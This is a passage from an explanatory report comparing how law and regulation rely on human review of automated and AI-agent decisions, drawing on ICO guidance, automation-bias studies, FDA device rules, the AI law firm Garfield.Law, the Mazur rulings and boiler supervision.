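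The ICO also held a call for evidence specifically on AI agents, which opened on 8 October 2026 and closed on 20 November. The 37-page document is not binding but will inform the statutory code, which the ICO must take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). At the launch, ICO official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, five of them on automated decisions. One of the five is about how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages.

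### A loan refused by a chain of agents

A freelance translator applies for a loan of £9,000, and five agents handle the application:

1. A broker's agent collects a year of bank statements.
2. A software vendor's agent sorts the transactions and estimates what the translator has left each month. Two clients pay quarterly, and the agent mistakes their payments for gifts. It arrives at £140, when the true figure is £520.
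3. A credit bureau's agent returns an acceptable score.
4. The lender's agent applies the lender's rule, which is to refuse anyone with less than £200 to spare.
5. A second agent at the lender writes the refusal letter and sends it.

The estimate of £140 determined the outcome, because the fourth agent, which appears to make the decision, only compares two numbers. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor may have made its own automated decision if it acts on its own account. If it only processes data on the lender's instructions, the lender is responsible for both steps and would have to explain the misread payments as well as the £200 rule.

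SCHUFA is less helpful where no single output dominates. For example, the lender might refuse an application because the score and the estimate were both slightly low and the broker's agent missed a payslip. Each step might then look preparatory. The refusal would still be the lender's automated decision, but the lender might have no record that explains it. Logs tracking the application across the companies' agents would help, which is presumably why the ICO asked about them.

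The lender could add a loan officer who confirms 40 refusals an hour, but 90 seconds for each is enough only to read the £140 figure, not to review a year of transactions. In the EU, the officer's signature would probably make no legal difference, because the lender would still be drawing strongly on the estimate. SCHUFA was decided after the UK left the EU, so UK courts do not have to follow it, but they may take it into account. The Act's reference to profiling supports a similar reading in the UK, and Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's note, describes the ICO's proposed meaning of "decision" as broad.

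The bank statements cause a further problem because they may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union. If the estimate uses what those payments reveal, the decision is based partly on sensitive data, and the UK's general permission no longer covers it. In practice, somebody therefore has a duty to configure the second agent to disregard those payments, though neither law calls it a configuration duty.

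### Whether a later review makes up for a missing one

The translator now asks for a human to review the decision. This could work better than a check beforehand, because the translator can explain about the quarterly clients, which no reviewer would have known from the file. The lender also has far fewer contested cases than applications, so its staff can spend half an hour on each. Under the European guidelines, someone with the authority and capability to change the result should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person provides. The UK Act itself requires only "human intervention on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the data, and sets no standard for the intervener's skill.

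But a later review helps only those who ask for it. It corrects more wrong refusals than prior review if

share of wrongly refused people who contest × share of those the later reviewer puts right > share of wrong refusals the prior reviewer would have caught.

If the lender wrongly refuses 50 people a month, a hurried prior reviewer who catches 30% of the mistakes would save 15 of them from refusal. If instead one in ten of the 50 contests the refusal and a careful later reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, only four people get their loans. For later review to help as many people as prior review, 37.5% would have to contest. These figures are invented, but they show why the duty to inform people matters so much. People who do not know that a machine refused them, or why, have little reason to object.

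There is reason to doubt that firms will tell people about automated decisions. In 2026 the ICO examined automated hiring and found that many employers did not clearly tell candidates how they used it, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. Many had also skipped the required risk assessment or done it badly.

Some mistakes will never reach a later reviewer. If the second agent had mistaken a loan from a relative for salary, the lender might have approved a debt that the translator could not repay, and people seldom contest an approval. The lender can reverse a refusal after three weeks, but if the money was for a deposit on a flat, someone else may have taken the flat by then.

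### Whether trained reviewers catch mistakes

All these rules rest on the premise that a competent reviewer offers real protection, which Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, challenged in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable through the assurance that a human will catch the errors. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before being allowed to adopt an algorithm.

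Green wrote before large language models came into wide use. Researchers have since tested the premise on doctors trained in this risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

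Three other physicians, who did not know the group assignments, marked the reasoning. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the adjusted difference in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 37 points.

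The physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. They had more than twelve minutes for each case, so they were not obviously rushed. However, the trial was small, the patients were fictitious, and half of the cases in one group came with wrong advice, a far higher rate than a hospital would tolerate. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it measured the harm done by bad advice rather than the overall effect of using the tool.

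Subject expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong.

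A later simulation also supports this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written cases, and the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among those with more training. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

This evidence fits poorly with the legal tests. The ICO's draft calls for a reviewer trained in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and Article 14 of the AI Act calls for one who is aware of automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan had received much of that training. A lender might do better to hire reviewers who have spent years assessing irregular incomes than to send new staff on an AI course.

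### Better conditions for review

Defenders of human review can reply that it fails because organisations set it up badly, and there is evidence for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs less, so a firm that buys software based on its staff's ratings may choose the worse interface.

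*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that explanations alone do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also finds that people defer more when an output is harder to check. That suggests showing the loan officer the two quarterly payments and the label the agent gave them, instead of a paragraph explaining why £140 is too little, so that the officer can spot the mistake in seconds.

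Authority is harder to test in an experiment, where nobody risks their job by disagreeing. The ICO's 2019 condition that reviewers must not fear a penalty is sensible, but a lender could undermine it by counting how many applications each officer clears in an hour.

More authority also gives reviewers more chances to be wrong. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that experts override good advice as well as bad. A reviewer improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

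If the lender's agents get 500 of 10,000 applications wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 200 decisions. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that introduces 190 new errors, for a net gain of ten correct decisions. If better agents get only 200 wrong, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and introduces 196. The lender would then make fewer mistakes if its officers reviewed only contested cases, where the applicant brings new facts and an override is more likely to be right. The UK now generally allows this, as long as no sensitive data is involved. In the EU, the arrangement would first have to fall under one of the three exceptions.

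## US medical device law: software that diagnoses without a doctor

In the United States, a developer can often sell software that advises doctors without proving to a regulator that the advice is good, as long as the doctor can check the reasoning behind it. If no professional can check the reasoning, the software generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. The law therefore accepts a competent reviewer in place of evidence about the software. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not exempt a high-risk system.

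### The four criteria for exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software, which helps professionals diagnose or treat patients, from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exemption. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria. The right-hand columns show how the criteria apply to the two versions of the prescription renewal described earlier.

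| Criterion | Software that recommends a renewal to a doctor | Agent that renews alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Met, if it uses only ordinary test results | Met, on the same condition |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | Doubtful if it offers only one option | Not met, because no professional receives a recommendation |
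| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | Met, if it explains itself well enough | Not met |

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by disclosing what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which of the patient's data are missing. Two of the FDA's example programs rank approved drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, and differ mainly in what the doctor can see. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the ones that best match the patient, so it is exempt. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

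The FDA will not exempt software for urgent decisions from device regulation, because a health professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning, and it notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt, but not if it estimates the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt either, however clearly it explains its reasoning.

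The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, whereas the SCHUFA case depended on how lenders actually used the score. Exempt software does not become a device just because doctors at a busy clinic accept every recommendation within five seconds. Their patients then depend on software that no regulator has examined and no doctor is really checking. The trial in Pakistan suggested that even trained physicians can miss flawed advice.

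### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued guidance on 6 January 2026 that widened the exemption in practice, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare it with the 2022 version in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It takes the same approach to several kinds of risk score that it used to regulate.

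Gonzalez and Newberger point out that software of this kind still fails the third criterion. The FDA has only chosen not to act against it and could reverse that decision. The new guidance also accepts less detailed explanations, partly to avoid overloading doctors with information. The FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, and Gonzalez and Newberger question whether it has put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety.

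The software that recommends prescription renewals would probably benefit, because "renew at the same dose" is often the only sensible option. But a doctor who sees one answer only has to agree with it, rather than choose from a list. The FDA therefore now relies more on doctors to review recommendations when they may be less likely to think for themselves.

### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a specialist

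Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects the condition without a specialist reading the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. IDx-DR would have been a medical device even if a specialist checked every result, because it analyses medical images. Because no specialist does, the maker had to show that the software's own diagnoses were accurate enough.

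Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye with a specific model of camera and upload them. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then either detects more than mild retinopathy and recommends that the patient see an eye care professional, or does not detect it and recommends another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

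The FDA's review, reproduced in *IDx-DR* by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a trial at ten primary care sites of 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The system's operators had never photographed eyes before and received one four-hour training session. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients with a different camera. Three experienced readers graded these images by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

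The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly cleared, was 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the targets set beforehand (85% and 82.5%), although the margin of error for sensitivity extended down to 81.9%.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have the condition the system detects. At these rates, the system would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 95 people who do not have the condition, so slightly more than half of the referrals would be unnecessary. An unnecessary referral means an unneeded appointment, but the 13 patients whose disease was missed would go home believing they could wait a year.

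Operators no longer need to know how to read a retina, but they do need to take a usable photograph, so the FDA requires the maker to provide a training programme and test whether the training works. If the system gives no result, the instructions require the clinic to retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye care provider. A physician still has to order the test, and should review the result and advise the patient about any referral.

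IDx-DR replaces only part of what a specialist does. It screens for one disease, and patients still need separate screening for glaucoma, according to its labelling. A specialist examining the same eye might have noticed something else, though many patients in primary care might not have seen a specialist at all.

The trial tested the software against expert readers and fixed targets but not against ordinary eye doctors, so it cannot show whether the software protects patients as well as the reviewer it replaces. It also did not measure whether using the software helped patients keep their sight. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

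### Who is liable for a missed case

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, has said that it carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use the system as labelled. Patients can then sue the company in place of the specialist who would have read the image, and the company has a financial reason to keep the software accurate.

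The promise was voluntary. The FDA's conditions for this type of device cover testing, training and labelling but not liability, so another maker could leave the risk with the clinic. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

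### Why an agent is harder to test

IDx-DR always receives the same kind of photograph and chooses between two diagnoses, and experts have an agreed scale for deciding which is right. This makes updates easy to test. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a newer version in 2022 based on data from the original trial. The maker did not have to recruit more patients, because the correct diagnoses for the original patients had not changed.

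Nobody could test the renewal agent this way. It decides what to ask a patient, which records to fetch, whether to renew and when to call a doctor, and competent doctors may disagree about several of those choices. Recorded conversations are of limited use in testing a new version, because the patient's answers depend on the agent's earlier questions, and a recording contains no reply to a question the old version didn't ask.

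The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists similar difficulties that the FDA has identified with generative AI, which produces text or other content. Users can type anything into these tools, and similar prompts can produce different outputs. The tools can also change when somebody updates the underlying model.

One solution is to keep the agent from making the most dangerous decision. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists what a health professional sets beforehand, including the type of insulin, the starting and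 maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, and what to do if glucose goes too high or too low.

In effect, the professional must configure UpDoc but does not approve each dose. The FDA required no clinical trial and relied instead on UpDoc's similarity to an existing insulin device, software testing, and studies of whether patients and professionals could use the app safely. Using a fixed algorithm removes one source of error, but the dose will still be wrong if the language model transcribes a spoken glucose reading of 180 as 280 and nobody notices.

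### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that developers update every few weeks. In its first application, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as the FDA confirmed in UpDoc's clearance letter.

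UpDoc's plan allows the company to make changes such as adding newly approved insulins, raising the maximum dose that professionals can set, and offering instructions in Spanish or Mandarin. Each change must pass every automated test, and the dosing logic must remain fixed. The FDA's summary does not list replacing the language model among the permitted changes.

These plans work when the maker knows roughly what it will change and how to tell whether the change was safe. Many agents depend on a model from another company, which may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The device maker could insist on advance notice or pay to keep using the old version. It could also rerun its tests every night to catch unannounced changes, as Innolitics has proposed to the FDA, but the tests would reveal a change only if it affected something they covered.

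### The FDA's position on generative AI and agents

The FDA has no separate rules for AI agents. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that some agents may be devices and others may not, depending on what they do.

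Under the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would be less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Software that tells a patient how to adjust their insulin would rank as high risk even though it only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk.

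The FDA is considering an approach to testing such software that is loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. Some scholars would extend this idea to licensing the AI itself. The agency accepts that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights), just as no medical student faces every possible case before graduating. The maker would first run standard tests of knowledge, safety and reliability, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps with actors playing patients or by running the software alongside normal care without showing anyone its output. Where there is no single right answer, the software could be compared with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician.

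This comes close to an agent-directed duty, because the software itself would have to meet a professional standard. Agents would face extra tests of whether they plan safely, notice when a tool has failed, and stop for a human before taking an irreversible step. If sending a prescription counted as irreversible, the renewal agent would need a doctor's approval for each renewal.

The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which earns money by helping companies through FDA review, supports this strongly because a trial tests only one version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring catches those failures only after patients have experienced them. One proposal is for clinicians to review a sample of the software's outputs, which would miss most harmful outputs unless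 the sample were large. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that it may need new legal powers for the monitoring.

Under any of these proposals, the device maker would have to prove that the finished product works. The company behind the underlying model could volunteer confidential information about it to the FDA. The device maker might therefore be responsible for a model that it cannot fully inspect.

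RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Until then, individual clearances may set the policy, as they did for change control plans. The FDA began approving those plans around 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

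## Legal services: an AI law firm and the limits of delegation

Legal regulators mostly license people and the firms they run, whereas the FDA clears products. A lawyer can delegate work to a trainee, a paralegal or software but still answers to the client, the court and the regulator for the result. Because an accountable person is already in place, it is fairly easy to bring an AI agent into a law firm. It is harder to say how much of the agent's work that person must review.

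### What American lawyers must check

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs, and an official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 5.3 requires managing and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that helpers who are not lawyers act in line with the lawyer's professional duties. A manager or supervisor who learns of misconduct in time to limit the damage but does nothing is responsible for it.

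ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts. Managers must set clear policies on its use and train their staff. How much of the output a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts may test the tool on some of them and check the results by hand. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read all the other contracts. For a court filing, the lawyer must check the citations.

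The contract example works if the remaining documents resemble the tested ones. But an agent that pursues debts will meet excuses and counterclaims that were not in any earlier file. The opinion deals with tools that research, draft and summarise, not with agents that file claims. It is also only advisory, since state courts and bar authorities make and enforce the binding rules.

### A debt claim through Garfield.Law

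England has gone further by licensing a law firm that provides its services through AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licensed Garfield.Law in March 2025 and announced the decision that May. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded the firm to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software combines a language model with a rule-based expert system that follows court procedure.

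Young describes the stages of a claim in *Introducing Garfield AI*, an episode of the firm's own podcast, Litigating AI. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* gives the prices and describes some of the checks.

| Stage | What the system does | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Reads the invoice and any contract, checks the time limit for suing, calculates interest and looks for signs that the debtor is insolvent | Supplies the documents and the facts |
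| First letter | Drafts and sends a polite reminder (£2) or a formal letter before action (£7.50) | Chooses the letter and checks its facts |
| Debtor's reply | Analyses the reply, asks the client about it and drafts a response | Answers the questions and approves the response |
| Claim | Drafts the claim form and the particulars, which state what is owed and why, and files them with the court electronically | Approves the documents and pays |
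| After filing | Applies for judgment if the debtor does not respond, helps negotiate time to pay if the debtor admits the debt, or prepares the case for trial if the debtor defends it | Approves each step |
| Hearing | Provides the trial documents but cannot argue the case | Speaks in person or hires a barrister |

Garfield is only partly an agent because it does the work within each step but waits for the client's approval before taking the next one. A client who is a plumber, for example, can see that a letter names the wrong customer but probably not that it applies the wrong interest rate. As a reviewer, the client can catch factual errors and confirm that they want to proceed, but they don't need legal competence to approve a step.

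### What the SRA required and who answers

The SRA took eight months to authorise the firm. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA's conditions were that the system must not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, or act without the client's approval. The SRA also sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and expected closer oversight during the launch.

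The licence terms on the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* include neither the ban on case law nor the need for client approval. These general terms permit the firm to conduct litigation of any size, as well as some probate and property work. The restrictions that make Garfield relatively safe therefore seem to depend on what the firm agreed with the SRA, and a client could not use the register to check whether those restrictions still apply.

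Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. In practice this mainly means Young, whom the register lists as head of both legal practice and finance. Utah's AI pilots also rely on a named prescriber, and financial regulators rely on named senior managers. The firm must also carry insurance, so a client who loses money through its negligence has someone to claim against.

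Young was admitted as a solicitor in 1999 and wrote some of Garfield's early code, so he is unusually well placed to supervise it. But he is also its chief executive, so he both decides whether the product is safe enough to sell and benefits from selling it. Under the SRA's general rule, someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years must supervise a firm's work. The rule does not require experience of software, so a later AI firm could satisfy it with a supervisor who knows debt law well but hardly understands the system.

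### Checking since the launch, and the results

At first, Young read every document before it went out. He told Legal IT Insider that he would move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach" (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*). The host of a later American Arbitration Association interview, *Garfield Law*, still introduced him as reviewing all the platform's outputs. In that interview, Young said the firm met the SRA every quarter, and Long described software that tracks each user's route through a claim and uses language models to work out what went wrong. The firm does not appear to have announced when sampling began or what share of documents a solicitor now reads.

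By June 2026, the firm's clients had started more than 600 claims, and it had recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to its own figures in Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. In May it won its first trial, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Garfield had prepared the claim, the response to a counterclaim and four witness statements. A barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing, and the Law Gazette reported that lawyers represented both sides.

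The trial shows that the system's documents could withstand an opponent's scrutiny in one case. The totals are weak evidence of safety because they include no error rate, complaint count or comparison with an ordinary firm. "Resolved" could also cover debts that clients settled for less or gave up on.

On a rough estimate, Young could probably have kept reading everything. If each of the 600 claims produced six documents and each document took ten minutes to check, the work would take 600 hours, or about 12 hours a week over a year. Ten times as many claims would take 6,000 hours, enough to occupy about four solicitors. Price is a more immediate constraint. At £45 an hour, spending ten minutes checking a £7.50 letter would use up the whole fee and leave nothing for the firm's other costs.

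### Mazur: may an unqualified person conduct litigation?

While Garfield was growing, the English courts were deciding what a solicitor may delegate to a human being. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys used another firm of solicitors to sue two former clients, Mrs Mazur and Mr Stuart, for unpaid fees. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) recounts that an employee, Peter Middleton, signed the particulars of claim although he had no certificate to practise. The defendants objected that he was unlawfully conducting litigation, which the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves for authorised people.

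In September 2025 the High Court ruled that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who conducted litigation but could not conduct it personally, even under supervision. An unauthorised employee who conducted litigation risked a criminal conviction. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes how the ruling shocked firms, which had long delegated such work routinely.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. According to its official summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the court based its reasoning on the meaning of "carry on the conduct of litigation". The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks themselves, such as issuing a claim. To "carry on" that conduct is to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. An employee can therefore perform any of the tasks while the solicitor still carries on the conduct of litigation.

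Delegation is lawful only if the solicitor keeps real control. For some work this means approving a step before the employee takes it, but for routine work regular meetings and checks on a sample of files may be enough. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) quotes Lady Justice Andrews's test of whether the employee is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If not, the employee commits an offence. Coupland (2026) confirms in *Mazur* that nobody is appealing further.

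The duty also covers only part of the work on a debt claim. The parties to the appeal largely agreed that gathering evidence, writing to the other side and doing work before a claim begins probably fall outside the conduct of litigation. Most of what Garfield does before filing may therefore need no authorised person under the Act, although the SRA's professional rules still apply to all of the firm's services.

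### Could software take the employee's place?

Mazur concerned a human employee, and the court did not decide how far a solicitor may rely on an AI agent. But the court's distinction between tasks and responsibility seems to apply to software too. If the solicitor who directs the litigation is the one carrying it on, it should matter little whether a paralegal or a program fills in the claim form.

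*Effective supervision*, guidance that the SRA rewrote in June 2026, strengthens this reading. It allows a solicitor to direct work through a standard process as long as staff must escalate anything unusual. In one example, a solicitor handling minor injury claims controls the template documents, reviews figures on caseloads and complaints, audits files, and personally decides whether a medical report supports the claim. This arrangement is close to a configuration duty combined with sampled review, and a firm could set up an agent in much the same way.

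Other parts of the guidance assume a human subordinate. Under that guidance, supervision should always include direct discussion between the supervisor and the person doing the work. A solicitor can ask a paralegal why a letter omits a payment and judge from the answer whether the paralegal understands the file. An agent will also produce an answer, but that answer may not accurately describe how it wrote the letter. A paralegal also has a reason to refuse unsupervised work, because they could be prosecuted. An agent cannot be prosecuted, so any deterrent has to work on the solicitor and the firm.

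The guidance's short passage on AI calls for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of its output, but does not specify whether somebody must read every document. Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, points out that the 2007 Act does not specify when an AI system stops being a solicitor's tool and starts, in substance, to run the case. If the system chooses the next step, drafts the claim and files it after only nominal review, he doubts that the named solicitor is really conducting the litigation.

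Garfield avoids part of this difficulty by having the client choose each step. However, the Court of Appeal noted that people who represent themselves may not delegate the conduct of their litigation to an unauthorised third party. A firm like Garfield therefore depends on its solicitor directing the work, even if the client has approved every page.

Mazur therefore probably permits an agent to pursue routine debts under a solicitor who designed or approved the process, samples the results and handles exceptions. It gives much weaker support to an agent that sets strategy. The guidance lists setting strategy and making substantive case decisions as signs that an unauthorised person has taken over.

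### Whether a named solicitor protects anyone

The argument for relying on a named solicitor is that someone with a career to lose will insist on a safer system. Garfield offers some support for this, since its founder built it around solicitors' professional duties, launched it gradually and accepted a ban on case law, which removes a well-known source of error. The SRA can also question one identifiable person about any letter, without having to work out whether the model, the software or the client caused a mistake.

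Datoo worries that a solicitor without the time or knowledge to challenge the output becomes a fuse, a component that fails so that the rest of the system does not. The SRA accepts that firms can check too little. In one of its fictional case studies, a firm with a great deal of high-risk work checks only a small sample because seeing every file is unrealistic. The SRA considers this ineffective and tells the firm to pay for enough supervision. If the same approach were applied to agents, the number of competent supervisors would limit how much high-risk work a firm could take on.

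This will matter more as AI firms move beyond small debts. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa eligibility and routes to citizenship (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). The supervision guidance lists deportation among the harms that call for closer oversight.

Recent court cases show that accountable lawyers often fail to check AI output even when the volume is small. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London found that 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client did with the help of AI, and the court referred him to the SRA. In *Johnson v. Dunn* a month later, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. One had added false citations from ChatGPT, and the other two had let the filings go out under their names without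 checking them. The judge reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, given the number of similar cases.

More cases followed in 2026. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes *Munir*, in which an immigration tribunal dealt with false citations in two cases and warned that lawyers who fail to supervise AI use will probably be referred to the SRA. In *Cork v Smith*, the large firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court by relying on AI search results, then reported itself to the SRA. Mason observes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that barely a week passes without another judgment criticising a lawyer or an unrepresented litigant.

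These cases show that personal liability does not reliably make people spend a few minutes looking up a citation, even when they are before a court. They are not evidence of how often lawyers check properly, because courts do not write judgments about correct citations. The ban on Garfield proposing case law may protect clients better than a warning to its solicitor would, because the ban does not depend on anyone staying alert.

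A ban on citations does not prevent misread invoices, and sampling works well for finding only some mistakes of that kind. Another of the SRA's fictional firms used a template for advice on leases for more than five years after the leases had changed. The supervising partner sampled none of the team's current work. Software could repeat such an error in every file, but a supervisor who compared even a few letters with the leases would notice it. A small sample would miss most rare errors, as with the prescription renewals.

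An opponent or a judge can catch invented citations by looking them up. But many debtors never answer a claim, and the court can then usually enter judgment for a fixed sum without a judge considering whether the debt is real. The debtor is not Garfield's client, approves none of its work and generally cannot sue the other side's solicitor for negligence. They can ask the court to set the judgment aside, but by then it may have damaged their credit record. A solicitor with time to read only some of the files could do the most good by reading the undefended ones before the system applies for judgment.

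## Boilers and machinery: how attendants gave way to certified controls

Solicitors are still working out how much of an agent's output they must read. Engineers faced a similar question earlier with steam boilers. Traditionally, a trained attendant had to stay with a boiler whenever it was running. In much of Europe, an owner can now leave a boiler unattended for up to three days if it can shut itself down safely and trained people regularly test the shutdown devices.

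The attendant's most important job was to watch the water level. If it drops too far, water no longer covers the hottest metal, which overheats and can give way, and the boiler may explode. A limiter, a device that cuts off the heat when a measurement passes a set point, now does this job. *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, attributes a significant increase in unmanned boilers mainly to more reliable electronic controls.

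### From constant attendance to a visit every three days

In the UK, a boiler's owner uses a risk assessment to decide how closely to supervise it. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024) describes five supervision arrangements. The guidance is not law, but an owner who follows it will normally comply with health and safety law.

| Arrangement | Where the competent operator must be | What makes this acceptable |
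|---|---|---|
| Local control and alarms | Beside the boiler at all times | Nothing further, so the controls can be very basic |
| Fail-safe and alarm | On site, within five minutes of the boiler house | The boiler shuts itself down safely after any malfunction |
| Automatic shutdown on limiters | Visits at least daily | Someone on site can respond to an alarm and call the operator |
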